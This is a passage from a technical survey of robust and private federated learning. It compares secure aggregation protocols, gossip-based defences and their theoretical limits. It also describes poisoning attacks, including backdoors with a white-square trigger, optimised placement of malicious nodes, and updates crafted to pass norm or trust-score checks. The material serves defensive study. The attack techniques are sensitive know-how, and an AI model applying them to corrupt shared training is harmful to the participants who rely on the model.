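With RoFL or ACORN-detect, one malicious client can block every round by sending an invalid message. EIFFeL is more flexible than the others because each client shares its whole update with all the other clients, which jointly check it, but with 1,000 clients this is far too much work for a phone. Ma and colleagues contradict themselves about EIFFeL, listing it as robust in their comparison but elsewhere grouping it with systems that may abort.

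ACORN-robust, the closest competitor to Armadillo, uses shared masks and finds cheating clients over several rounds. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Most of the difference was waiting time. The server waits for a fixed period in each round and treats late clients as dropouts. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients overall can lose 3.3% per round over three rounds, but only 1.1% per round over nine. The server therefore has to wait longer for slow phones with ACORN-robust, 22.5 to 25.5 seconds per round compared with 12 seconds for Armadillo.

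ACORN-robust's designers never implemented it, so Ma and colleagues estimated its clients' computation by counting operations. They left out its server's computation, an omission that favours ACORN-robust.

Armadillo's clients do about 1.6 times as much computation. On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, a client needed about 1.1 seconds for an update with roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. It uploaded 166 to 660 kilobytes. If computation time and upload size keep growing linearly with the number of parameters, a model with 10 million parameters would take about two and a half hours per round and require a 320-megabyte upload. Ma and colleagues say the system is meant for small models.

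They also limit each entry of an update to the 13 whole numbers from −6 to 6, so that the sum over 5,000 clients does not wrap around. They measured time and communication but did not train a model, so the effect of this coarse rounding on accuracy is unknown.

### What Armadillo assumes

The server must be honest but curious, meaning it follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can, including by colluding with malicious clients. An actively malicious server, like those in the previous section, could break secrecy. For example, it could forward an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment, which would lead an honest decryptor to make a complaint that reveals the share.

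Ma and colleagues set the main parameters for at most 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts. Their speed comparison allows up to 10% of each, which requires a committee of as many as 832 members. These limits hold only if the attacker chooses which clients to corrupt before the committee is drawn and the operator can keep out fake clients. A random committee would give little protection if the attacker could break into the decryptors' phones afterwards.

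### Disruption and poisoning

Armadillo resists disruption, which Ma and colleagues define to mean that malicious clients can affect the sum only by choosing false updates within the permitted limits. Armadillo does not guarantee that such updates do little harm to the model, which resistance to poisoning would also require.

In the five-client example with a length limit of 2, an attacker that sends −96 fails its proof, and the server averages the other four updates. An attacker that sends −2 passes and lowers the average to 0.4. A client that trains on mislabelled data or plants a backdoor also passes if its update is within the limit.

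The system therefore protects about as well as norm clipping. That may be enough when attackers are very rare, but norm clipping failed against PoisonedFL when one client in six was fake. Ma and colleagues call norm limits a first line of defence and acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks evade them.

In one reported experiment, a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates' lengths almost stopped backdoors that depend on scaled-up updates. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see those lengths, so the operator would have to estimate a suitable limit from public data or a trial run and adjust it as honest updates become shorter during training.

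### Adding up updates in small groups

The server can still compare updates to some extent if it divides the clients into random groups, securely adds up each group's updates, and applies a median or another robust rule to the group averages. It then sees one vector per group instead of one per client.

One malicious client is enough to corrupt a group's average. If a share ε of clients is malicious, a group of g clients contains at least one with probability

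1 − (1 − ε)^g.

With 5% malicious clients, the probability that a group contains at least one of them is 49% for groups of 13 and 51% for groups of 14. When groups have more than 13 clients, most are likely to be contaminated, and the median no longer protects against malicious clients even though 95% of clients are honest. The largest group size that keeps the probability below one half is 68 with 1% malicious clients, 6 with 10% and 3 with 20%.

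Even below these sizes, most groups in a round can be contaminated by chance. If each group counts as one participant, the sample-size formula of Allouah and colleagues gives the number of groups needed to avoid this. The table assumes 5% malicious clients, 500 rounds and a 99% chance of avoiding such a round.

| Clients per group | Chance that a group is contaminated | Groups needed | Clients needed per round |
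|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 10% | 26 | 52 |
| 5 | 23% | 71 | 355 |
| 10 | 40% | 616 | 6,160 |
| 13 | 49% | about 34,000 | about 446,000 |
| 14 | 51% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Privacy requires large groups. In a group of two, a client that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the group's sum to expose its partner's, whereas in a group of ten, nine clients would have to collude. Work cited by Ma and colleagues shows that a server can also infer clients' data from the sums of many rounds if it does not choose the participants carefully.

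With 5% malicious clients, groups of about five are a reasonable compromise for a system that can reach several hundred phones at once, though they give much weaker privacy than a single sum over all the phones. Grouping helps the robust rule in one respect, because averages of several honest clients' updates vary less than individual updates, which makes it harder for attackers to go unnoticed. The operator can also require each client to prove that its update's length is within a set limit, which bounds how far malicious clients can shift their group's average.

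### DSFL: two servers and overlapping groups

Another approach splits each update between two servers, so that neither can read it alone. In an earlier system called LSFL, a client sends one server its update plus random noise, and sends the other its update minus the same noise. The average of the two versions is the true update.

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious flaw in LSFL. To detect outliers, LSFL's main server sends a helper server the difference between half of each client's second version and the average model. The average is the same for every client, so it cancels when the helper subtracts one client's difference from another's. If one client reveals its second version to the helper, the helper can work out all the others and reconstruct every update.

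DSFL replaces these individual differences with group totals:

1. The helper assigns clients to overlapping groups, adds up its versions of the updates within each group, and sends the totals to the main server.
2. The main server uses its own versions to complete each group's average and measures how far this is from the average over all clients.
3. Each client's score is the sum of these distances over all its groups. The helper keeps the clients whose scores are closest to the median.
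4. The two servers combine their versions of the selected clients' updates into a new model.

Each client also has credits, which it gains when the helper selects it and loses when it does not. The helper excludes clients that run out. In the basic setup, ten clients form six groups of three and one group of all ten.

With 20% malicious clients, about 49% of groups of three contain at least one malicious client. DSFL can still work because a malicious client makes all its groups look unusual, whereas an honest client may also belong to groups without one. But each client's score is a sum over its groups, so an honest client tends to get a higher score if the helper happens to put it in more groups.

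DSFL protects privacy better than LSFL, but the protection is still fragile. The main server holds its own version of every update. If two members of a group of three give it their other versions, it can subtract these from the group's total and reconstruct the third member's update. Herath and colleagues write in their abstract that DSFL removes the need for servers that do not collude, but their privacy argument assumes that the servers do not collude.

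They report an overhead of 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. The data figure cannot include the updates themselves. The smallest network they tested has more than a million parameters, so one update takes up about 4.7 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and each client sends two versions.

The reported accuracy was 97.15% on CIFAR-10 and 68.60% on CIFAR-100 in tests with up to 30% malicious clients, which mislabelled their data and reversed their updates. Plain averaging fell to 9.39% under a moderate attack. These attacks are fairly crude, and the tests did not include small coordinated shifts.

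### ByzSFL: clients prove their own weights

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, let each client calculate how much its own update should count and prove that it did the calculation correctly. The weights come from an existing method, FLTrust, in which a server trains on a small trusted dataset to produce a reference update g*. The trust score of client i is

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(g*, gᵢ)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The method scales every update to the length of g*, multiplies it by its score, and divides the sum of the results by the sum of the scores.

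For example, if the reference is (1, 0) and a client's update is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. Scaling the update to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the score gives (0.36, 0.48). If an attacker sends (−100, 0), the cosine is −1, so the update has no influence.

Each client encrypts its weighted update and its score and attaches a zero-knowledge proof. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values but cannot decrypt them. A second server holds the decryption key and receives only the totals. The second server must not collude with the first or with any client.

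ByzSFL allows much finer checks than a length limit. Fan and colleagues say that FLTrust can withstand more than 90% malicious clients because it compares updates with a reference instead of with the majority. That tolerance depends on a trusted dataset that represents the clients' data well. For example, a children's hospital would get a weight of zero if its update were at right angles to the reference.

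The proof shows only that a client calculated its weight correctly, not that it trained honestly. In ByzSFL, every client receives the reference update to calculate its score. An attacker can therefore design an update that points partly in the reference direction and partly in a harmful one, and know its weight in advance.

Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. The main reason is that its encryption only has to support addition, while schemes that let a server compute cosines on encrypted data are much slower. Encryption still makes updates much larger, because each client encrypts every parameter separately. With a common 2,048-bit key, one encrypted parameter takes 512 bytes, so an update with 10 million parameters would grow from 40 megabytes to about 5 gigabytes. Each client also has to produce a proof, which takes time, although the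 proofs are short and quick to check. ByzSFL therefore suits a consortium of hospitals with small models better than a network of phones.

### PPBR: privacy in an edge-server hierarchy

A hierarchy needs secrecy in both tiers, because an edge server's model can reveal information about the devices in its area. Zhou, Zheng and Jia (2024), in *Towards robust and privacy-preserving federated learning in edge computing*, combined privacy noise with a robust rule based on the similarity of updates. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPBR*, instead use noise only to choose clients and use encryption to combine their models:

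1. Each device calculates the proportions of positive, negative and zero values among a random selection of its model's coordinates. It adds noise to these three numbers and sends them to its edge server.
2. The edge server divides its devices into two clusters based on these numbers and keeps the larger one.
3. The remaining devices calculate their momentum and mask it. The edge server uses secure aggregation to average the masked vectors.
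4. With the help of encryption, the cloud learns the length of each edge server's average but not its contents. It discards those whose length is far from the median and shortens any remaining ones that exceed the median.
5. The cloud securely averages the results, removes the remaining masks and updates the global model.

He and colleagues assume that the cloud is honest but curious and that fewer than half of the clients and edge servers are Byzantine. They prove that the protocol protects privacy, and they bound how far the noise shifts the cluster centres, but the evidence for its robustness comes only from simulations.

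PPBR was tested with 240 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, against six attacks that included small coordinated shifts and reversed updates. On evenly distributed data with 30% of clients malicious, PPBR came closest to the accuracy that plain averaging reached without attacks (95.66% on MNIST and 88.13% on Fashion-MNIST). It also lost the least accuracy as the malicious share rose to 40%. The six other robust rules in the comparison had the advantage of working on the updates directly, without privacy noise.

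The encryption took each client less than half a second per round, but it added 36 megabytes of traffic for MNIST and 133 for Fashion-MNIST. With six edge servers, the cloud needed up to ten seconds for its encrypted calculations. He and colleagues cite about 13 seconds of additional computation per client for secure aggregation with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters.

It is unclear how much the clustering contributes to these results. A privacy parameter ε controls the noise, and larger values mean less noise and weaker privacy. The paper's formula gives the noise an average length of about 3/ε, which is 1.0 for ε = 3 and 0.3 for ε = 10. If an honest update has 55% positive and 45% negative values, reversing it swaps these proportions and moves the reported point by only 0.14. Even at ε = 10, the noise is about twice the difference the edge server has to detect.

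He and colleagues report that the filter kept more than 80% of honest clients at ε = 3. This figure does not measure how many malicious clients the filter removed, since a filter that kept everyone would score 100%. Accuracy came close to its best level only when ε was above 10 and each edge server had more than 40 clients.

More fundamentally, the protocol does not tie the three reported numbers to the model that a device later submits. A malicious device could report ordinary proportions, join the larger cluster and then submit any model. None of the six simulated attacks did this. As in the example of 81 devices, one device can control a plain average at its edge server, and the cloud would then limit the length of the result but not its direction. If most edge servers had such a device, the attackers could also set the median length. A zero-knowledge proof could tie the reported proportions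 to the submitted model, but this would add to every device's work.

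## Peer-to-peer training on a fixed network

Every arrangement so far has had at least one server to combine the updates. In peer-to-peer training, the nodes of a network, such as hospitals or sensors with a short radio range, exchange models directly with their neighbours. This section covers networks whose links stay the same throughout training.

### Gossip averaging

In each round, a node trains its own copy of the model, then moves it towards its neighbours' copies. If x_i is node i's model, w_ij the weight of its link to node j, and η a step size, the second part is

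x_i ← x_i − η · Σ_j w_ij(x_i − x_j).

Suppose a central node holds the value 10 and has links to four others, which hold 0 and have no other links. With weights of 1 and a step size of 0.2, the central node falls by 0.2 × 40 = 8, from 10 to 2, and each of the others rises from 0 to 2. All five now hold the average. Each link changes the values at its two ends by equal and opposite amounts, so the average over all nodes never changes.

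Most networks need many such steps. The speed depends on the algebraic connectivity, μ₂, which is small when the network is easy to cut in two. To define it, give each node a number v_i so that the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero, and calculate

Σ over links of w_ij(v_i − v_j)² / Σ_i v_i².

μ₂ is the smallest value this ratio can take. If only a few links join two halves of a network, giving +1 to one half and −1 to the other makes the ratio small, because only those few links contribute.

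In a ring of 20 nodes with unit weights, μ₂ is about 0.098, and the most persistent differences take about 28 gossip steps to halve. If all 20 nodes are linked to one another, one step is enough, but each node sends more data. With a 40-megabyte model, it sends 760 megabytes per step, compared with 80 in the ring.

### Why the number of attackers no longer describes the threat

A Byzantine node in a gossip network can send two neighbours different values without either seeing what the other received, whereas a client that reports to a server sends it one update per round. The node's direct influence also depends on its links, so He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, call the total fraction of Byzantine nodes irrelevant. One attacker with heavily weighted links to every node can influence the whole network, and many attackers may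 have very little effect if their links are lightly weighted.

They give an example in which one attacker is enough. Two groups, A and B, have 1,000 nodes each, and every node is linked to all the others in its group. One honest link joins the groups, and one Byzantine node has a link to each group. All of A's nodes hold 0. In one case, B's nodes also hold 0, and the attacker pretends to represent a third group that holds 1. The right average is 0. In the other case, B's nodes hold 1, and the attacker pretends to represent a group that holds 0. The right average is 0.5. Group A receives one report of 0 and one of 1 in both cases, so it must get the average wrong in at least one of them, although only one node in 2,001 is Byzantine.

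Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, measure the threat by β, the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. With unit weights, β is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. They also need the μ₂ of the honest subnetwork, what remains after removing the Byzantine nodes and their links.

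### Summing differences robustly

Their framework, robust gossip, keeps the gossip step but replaces the sum with a robust rule F:

x_i ← x_i − η · F(w_ij, x_i − x_j for every neighbour j).

F should come close to the sum of the differences from honest neighbours alone. Writing z_j for the difference x_i − x_j, Gaucher and colleagues require that

‖F − Σ_honest w_ij z_j‖² ≤ ρβ · Σ_honest w_ij‖z_j‖²,

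where ρ measures the quality of the rule and smaller values are better. The definition resembles the robustness coefficient κ, but it measures honest neighbours' distance from the node itself instead of their spread around their own average. If all the honest neighbours already agree with a node, attackers cannot move it at all.

A more obvious design, in which each node adopts a robust average of the models around it, gives a biased result on a sparse network. Suppose each node in the five-node example replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. The central node goes to 2 and the others to 5. If they keep doing this, all five settle at 3.85 instead of 2, because the central node counts in five averages and each of the others in only two.

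Median and trimmed-mean rules add a further bias because they discard whatever is rare locally. He and colleagues demonstrated this without any attackers, on two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With the geometric median, the trimmed mean and a filter called MOZI, accuracy stalled at about 50%. The node at each end of the link received many similar models from its own group and one unusual model from the other, so its aggregation rule discarded the only model with information about the missing digits.

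The groups could converge to different solutions even when their data were alike. In a CIFAR-10 test with the geometric median and trimmed mean, the average model within each group was over 80% accurate, but the average model across both groups was less than 30% accurate.

For robust gossip, Gaucher and colleagues prove that one step multiplies the honest nodes' mean squared distance from their original average by at most

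1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρβ).

The step therefore helps if μ₂ is greater than 2ρβ, that is, if the honest network is connected well enough to pull its members together faster than the attackers can pull them away.

Repeating the step makes honest nodes agree as closely as desired, but the Byzantine nodes can shift the honest nodes' average a little each time. In a complete network with 80 honest nodes, two Byzantine nodes and a rule with ρ = 2, the total squared shift is at most about a fifth of the honest nodes' initial variance. With 20 honest nodes and the same two Byzantine nodes, the bound is about three times that variance, so the honest nodes could agree on a value worse than what they started with.

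In training, this produces another error floor proportional to the heterogeneity ζ². Running several gossip steps between training steps lowers the floor but multiplies the traffic.

### The limit for any algorithm

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that if μ₂ is at most 2β, no algorithm can guarantee to bring honest nodes closer to their average on every network with these two bounds. The honest part of the network has at least the given μ₂, and honest nodes give Byzantine neighbours a weight of at most β.

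The proof uses three groups of nodes of equal size. Each node links to every other node in its own group and to k nodes in each of the other two. One group is entirely Byzantine, but the honest nodes do not know which.

1. Suppose group 1 holds the value x, group 2 reports x and group 3 reports y. If group 3 is the Byzantine one, the honest nodes already agree perfectly, so any algorithm that guarantees improvement must leave them at x.
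2. Group 2 could be the Byzantine one instead. Group 1 receives the same messages in that case, so it must again stay at x.
3. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold x and y. Group 3 reports x to group 1 and y to group 2. By the previous steps, neither group can move, and they never get any closer.

In this network β is k and μ₂ is 2k, which is exactly the limit. Adding honest neighbours within a group does not help. With k = 1 and 1,000 nodes in each group, every honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no algorithm can guarantee progress.

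Suppose a complete network has H honest nodes and B Byzantine nodes, with unit weights. When the numbers v_i add up to zero, the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all pairs equals H times the sum of v_i², so μ₂ = H. Every honest node has B Byzantine neighbours, so β = B. The condition μ₂ > 2β then becomes H > 2B, so fewer than one third of the nodes can be Byzantine.

A trusted server can withstand attackers who make up almost half of the participants. The difference comes from step 3, in which the attackers send each honest group messages that support the value it already holds. They could not do this if they had to send everyone the same message.

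This limit does not tighten as models get larger, unlike the one Mclaughlin and colleagues had to work around. Their problem required honest nodes to agree exactly on a point among their starting values, whereas robust gossip only has to reduce the average squared error.

### CS₊, a practical clipping rule

Gaucher and colleagues recommend CS₊, a rule that shortens the longest differences before adding them up. With unit weights, the clipping threshold is the length of the 2β-th longest difference. With other weights, the threshold is the largest length for which differences at least that long have a total weight of 2β or more.

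Suppose β is 1 and a node holding 1.0 has five neighbours, which report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −96. These differ from the node's value by 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 97. The second-largest difference is 0.2, so CS₊ treats the −96 as 0.2 below the node's value. With a step size of 0.2, plain gossip would move the node to −18.4, gossip with the honest neighbours alone would move it to 1.04, and CS₊ leaves it at 1.0.

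The factor of two ensures that the attackers cannot set the threshold alone. Byzantine neighbours have a total weight of at most β, so at least half of the weight at or above the threshold belongs to honest neighbours. An attacker's influence on a node is therefore limited by how much the node disagrees with some honest neighbour, and it shrinks as the honest nodes converge. A fixed threshold lacks this property, and Gaucher and colleagues note that it cannot satisfy their definition.

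CS₊ has ρ = 2, so its guarantee requires μ₂ > 4β. In a complete network this means H > 4B, so fewer than one fifth of the nodes can be Byzantine. The paper also describes a version with ρ = 1 that would reach the one-third limit, but it requires knowing which neighbours are honest. Whether a practical rule can reach that limit is an open question.

Like the trimmed mean, CS₊ needs an upper bound on the attackers as an input, but its bound applies to each neighbourhood. Nodes can choose suitable link weights without knowing the whole network. Each node tells its neighbours how many links it has, and the weight of a link is 1/(1 + the larger of its two nodes' link counts). An honest node with d links therefore gives a Byzantine neighbour a weight of at most 1/(d + 1), whatever link count that neighbour claims.

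If messages may arrive late, a node can go ahead once the missing neighbours have a total weight of at most β. The guarantee then requires μ₂ > 8β.

### From a ring to a complete network

The table applies these conditions to networks with 20 honest nodes and unit weights. The last two columns show how many Byzantine neighbours every honest node could have with the guarantee still holding.

| Links among the 20 honest nodes | μ₂ | General limit | CS₊ |
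|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| Two complete groups of 10, one link between them | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 5 grid that wraps around at the edges | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Two complete groups of 10, each node with 4 links to the other group | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Complete network | 20 | 9 | 4 |

In the ring, the guarantee fails if even one node has a Byzantine neighbour, because 2β would then be 2 and μ₂ is only 0.098. Larger rings are worse, since μ₂ falls to about a quarter of its value each time the number of nodes doubles. In the second row, every node has at least nine honest neighbours, but the single link between the groups keeps μ₂ almost as low as in the ring.

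He et al. recommend adding a few random links to poorly connected networks. In their two-group test, one extra link nearly doubled their measure of connectivity, from 0.015 to 0.029, and sped up training with their clipping method.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) objects that guarantees of this kind depend on where the attackers are and require a highly connected network. Both objections are correct. An operator does not know which nodes are Byzantine, so it cannot calculate μ₂ for the honest part of the network.

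The operator can, however, calculate μ₂ for the whole network, and removing the Byzantine nodes lowers it by at most β. This is because, when the honest nodes are assigned any numbers that add up to zero and the Byzantine nodes are assigned 0, the links to Byzantine nodes add at most β times the sum of squares to the numerator of the ratio that defines μ₂. CS₊ is therefore safe wherever the attackers are if the whole network's μ₂ is greater than 5β, though the operator still has to assume a value for β.

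### Losing the guarantee is not failure

The limit means that at least one network with the given μ₂ and β defeats every algorithm, but other networks with the same values might not. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on other network properties might allow more attackers for particular designs.

In experiments, methods can work well even when their guarantees do not apply. He et al. trained on MNIST with ten honest nodes, which had two links each on average, and two attackers. With unit weights, μ₂ cannot exceed 1 in such a network, so even one Byzantine neighbour breaks the condition. Their clipping method still performed well under all the attacks they tried, including reversed gradients, wrong labels and small coordinated shifts.

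These results are encouraging, but they show only that the tested attacks failed. There is no proof that a better attack on a sparse network would also fail.

### ClippedGossip and nearest-neighbour averaging

Two earlier methods are special cases of robust gossip. One of them, ClippedGossip by He and colleagues, also clips each neighbour's difference from the node's own model. It was the first method with a proven convergence rate for neural-network-like losses on sparse networks with heterogeneous data.

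The weakness is that the proof uses a threshold based on the honest neighbours' differences, which a node could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) makes the same objection. The experiments used a practical threshold based on a node's closest neighbours, but the proof does not cover it.

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduced nearest-neighbour averaging, which assumes that every node can reach every other. If up to b of the n nodes may be Byzantine, each node waits for n − b − 1 models from other nodes, discards the b farthest from its own, and averages the rest with its own. This differs from nearest-neighbour mixing, which a server runs before another aggregation rule.

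With one exchange per training step, the original proof covers up to one Byzantine node in 11. It covers almost one in five if the number of exchanges grows with log n and training takes more steps. The nodes use a broadcast protocol with digital signatures to stop a Byzantine node from sending different models to different nodes. He et al. note that such protocols are not available when nodes can reach only their neighbours.

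The next table compares the guarantees for a single gossip step, as Gaucher and colleagues calculate them. It includes IOS, another rule for sparse networks, which repeatedly removes outliers. The last column applies each condition to a complete network with 81 honest nodes.

| Rule | Condition | Byzantine nodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | μ₂ > 2β | 40 |
| CS₊ | μ₂ > 4β | 20 |
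| Nearest-neighbour averaging | μ₂ > 8β | 10 |
| ClippedGossip, if nodes knew who was honest | μ₂ > 8β | 10 |
| IOS | μ₂ ≥ 8β√H | 1 |

Under this framework's analysis, ClippedGossip tolerates a much larger share of attackers than earlier estimates suggested. Farhadkhani and colleagues, for example, list that share as one in 10,240.

They also compared the methods experimentally on CIFAR-10, with 16 nodes, three of them Byzantine. Nearest-neighbour averaging with momentum almost matched training without attacks, under four attacks. Three in 16 is well above the one-in-11 limit of its guarantee for a single exchange, so this is another method that worked beyond its guarantee. ClippedGossip worked when the attack was wrong labels but fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, under two of the other attacks. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ClippedGossip, because the experiments used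 a fixed clipping threshold instead of the adaptive one that He and colleagues had proposed.

Clipping has an advantage over discarding when an honest neighbour's model is unusual, because the clipped model still has some influence. Neither approach helps a node whose only link to a different group is indistinguishable from an attack. If that node has to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour and its own group already agrees, CS₊ reduces the link's influence almost to zero. With four such links, the second-longest difference is a real difference between the groups, so information from the other group reaches the node.

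### Attacks on the weakest cut

Attacks designed for a server do not exploit the shape of a network, so He and colleagues introduced Dissensus, which does. Its attackers pull each honest node away from its honest neighbours. Against plain gossip, they can cancel the gossip step, so that each honest node in effect trains alone. He and colleagues found that, as the attackers' link weight grew, the attack effectively disconnected two weakly connected groups, and the average model over both groups became worse than the average within each.

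Gaucher and colleagues developed a stronger attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, which accounts for effects beyond the next gossip step. It finds the weakest cut in the honest network and pushes the two sides apart. Gossip removes differences across this cut most slowly, so the attack's effects last longest there.

The experiments used MNIST and 26 honest nodes in two complete groups of 13. Each node had eight links to the other group, which makes μ₂ equal to 16. The guarantee for CS₊ therefore covers up to three Byzantine neighbours per node, and no algorithm can have a guarantee for eight or more. The tests used between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours per node.

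The new attack damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and the sparse-network version of nearest-neighbour averaging more than Dissensus or "a little is enough" did. CS₊ was highly resilient. Nearest-neighbour averaging failed before the theoretical limit, which is consistent with its weaker guarantee.

These results support the theory's ranking of the rules, but the evidence is narrow. The two-group design comes from the impossibility proof, and each training experiment used a single random seed. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the network's structure sometimes raised the training loss without a matching fall in test accuracy.

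### Where an attacker would place its nodes

Most experiments fix the attackers' positions and then measure how much harm they can do. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) treats the choice of nodes as part of the attack. Attackers in a hierarchy could gain by concentrating under a few edge servers, while their best positions in a gossip network depend on how influence spreads over many steps.

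Gabrielli and Tolomei measure this spread with a score called Byzantine Placement Influence. W is the matrix of gossip weights, including the weight each node gives its own model. The entry of Wᵗ for nodes i and k is the share of node k's influence that reaches node i in exactly t steps. The score adds these entries over all Byzantine nodes k and all steps from 1 to T, then averages over the honest nodes i.

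In a ring where each node gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours, a Byzantine node has an influence of 1/3 on an adjacent node after one step. Its influence on a node two links away is zero after one step and 1/9 after two. Calculating the score requires only the network and the number of rounds, with no training runs. The score also accounts for overlap, since two attackers next to the same nodes reach fewer honest nodes than two in different parts of the network.

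There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nodes from 50. To avoid trying them all, Gabrielli and Tolomei add one node at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most, and then swap single nodes until no swap raises it further.

They tested six families of networks with 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, and an average of four to five links per node:

- a ring of small complete groups;
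- "dragonfly" networks, which have more links between such groups;
- scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links;
- networks of loosely connected communities;
- networks with a dense core and a sparse edge;
- geometric networks, which link nodes that are physically close.

The nodes trained on evenly distributed MNIST data for 30 rounds with plain gossip. In the untargeted attack, Byzantine nodes added a large constant error to their models. In the backdoor attack, they trained their models to label any image with a small white square as 0. The table compares results for random placement and the optimised placement, averaged over five runs.

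| Network | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, optimised | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 points | 20.8 points | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Communities | 16.1 points | 21.3 points | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Core and edge | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
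| Geometric | 15.2 points | 20.6 points | 32.3% | 48.9% |

Placement made little difference in networks where all positions are similar, such as the dragonfly networks. Where some nodes are much better connected than others, placement roughly doubled or tripled the backdoor's success. A backdoor is more sensitive to position because its effect fades within a few links of its source.

An attacker does not always need the new score. Choosing the nodes with the most links lowered accuracy by 19.6 points in the scale-free networks, almost as much as the optimised placement did, but the same method was barely better than random placement in the geometric networks. The score's main benefit is that it works well across all six network families.

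### What happened under a robust rule

The score assumes plain gossip, so Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested it against BALANCE, a defence from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024). A node using BALANCE accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own, then averages the accepted models with its own.

They reused two 20-node networks from the original evaluation of BALANCE, first with the same four attacker positions and then with optimised ones. Changing only the positions raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in the ring. In a separate 300-round test of an untargeted attack, the original positions did little harm, while the optimised ones caused a steadily growing loss of accuracy.

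BALANCE sometimes made the backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest that the filter gives more influence to malicious models that pass it. The settings may also have contributed. The acceptance limit starts at 1.5 times the length of a node's own model and falls only to about 0.9 times, so a backdoored model can easily stay within it. Accepted neighbours receive 75% of the weight, compared with 67% under plain averaging in a ring.

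μ₂ also gives a simpler explanation of the ring result. Each node in a ring has two neighbours, so Byzantine nodes that are not all side by side split the honest nodes into separate pieces. The honest part of the network then has a μ₂ of zero, and no algorithm can reliably pass information between the pieces. Four attackers side by side, however, leave the other 16 nodes connected.

### Which earlier evaluations are in doubt

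The original tests of BALANCE are the clearest case, because the new study repeated them and got a very different result. The tests of MOZI (also called UBAR) placed attackers at random in random networks. Those tests may also be too favourable, particularly if some nodes had many more links than others, but nobody has yet rerun them with optimised attacker positions.

The evidence for ClippedGossip is mixed. In the tests on grids and near-rings, He and colleagues built the honest network first, then added attackers and connected them to randomly chosen nodes. The attackers therefore never replaced an honest node that others depended on, which makes these attacks easier to withstand than a real break-in. But in the two-group tests, the researchers deliberately placed attackers next to the link between the groups, a position from which they could do great harm.

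Gaucher and colleagues tested networks in which every honest node had the same number of Byzantine neighbours. This setup is demanding because attackers target all the honest nodes at once, but it leaves out uneven placements of attackers. Their proof covers uneven placements as long as μ₂ and β meet the condition. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour averaging on a complete network, where all positions are equivalent, so their tests do not have this gap.

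The placement study did not test CS₊, ClippedGossip or nearest-neighbour averaging, so it does not show that they would fail as BALANCE did. Its attacker is unusually well informed, with a full map of the network, and can freely choose which nodes to compromise before training starts. Such an attacker is plausible for a published network of hospitals, but much less so for a large network of private devices. The attacker's advantage also depends on nodes keeping fixed positions, and much of it would disappear if nodes drew new peers at random in every round.

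## Peer-to-peer training with randomly chosen peers

In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui have every node draw new peers in each round, which removes the advantage of a good position in the network. They call this method robust pull-based epidemic learning (RPEL), where "epidemic" refers to how models spread from node to node.

RPEL assumes that any node can contact any other about equally easily, as computers on the internet can, so it does not suit sensors that can reach only their neighbours.

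### One round of RPEL

1. Each node computes a gradient on a random batch of its own data, adds it to its momentum and takes a training step.
2. It picks s other nodes at random and asks them for their models.
3. It combines these s models with its own, using a rule that tolerates b̂ false ones among the s + 1.

Step 3 would bias the result on a fixed network, but in RPEL every node has the same chance of being picked, so all honest models count equally on average.

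Having nodes pull models, instead of receiving whatever others push to them, prevents attackers from flooding a node with their own models. Suppose 200 of 1,000 nodes are Byzantine and each honest node pushes its model to 15 random others. A node then receives about 12 honest models, but all 200 attackers can also push to it. If the node instead pulls 15 models from random peers, only about three come from attackers, however many messages they try to send.

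Attackers can still delay their replies to slow training down. RPEL assumes that honest nodes answer within a known time, so a node can safely ignore any peer that misses the deadline. El Mrini and colleagues leave open how to handle honest nodes that can also be arbitrarily slow.

### How many peers each node has to ask

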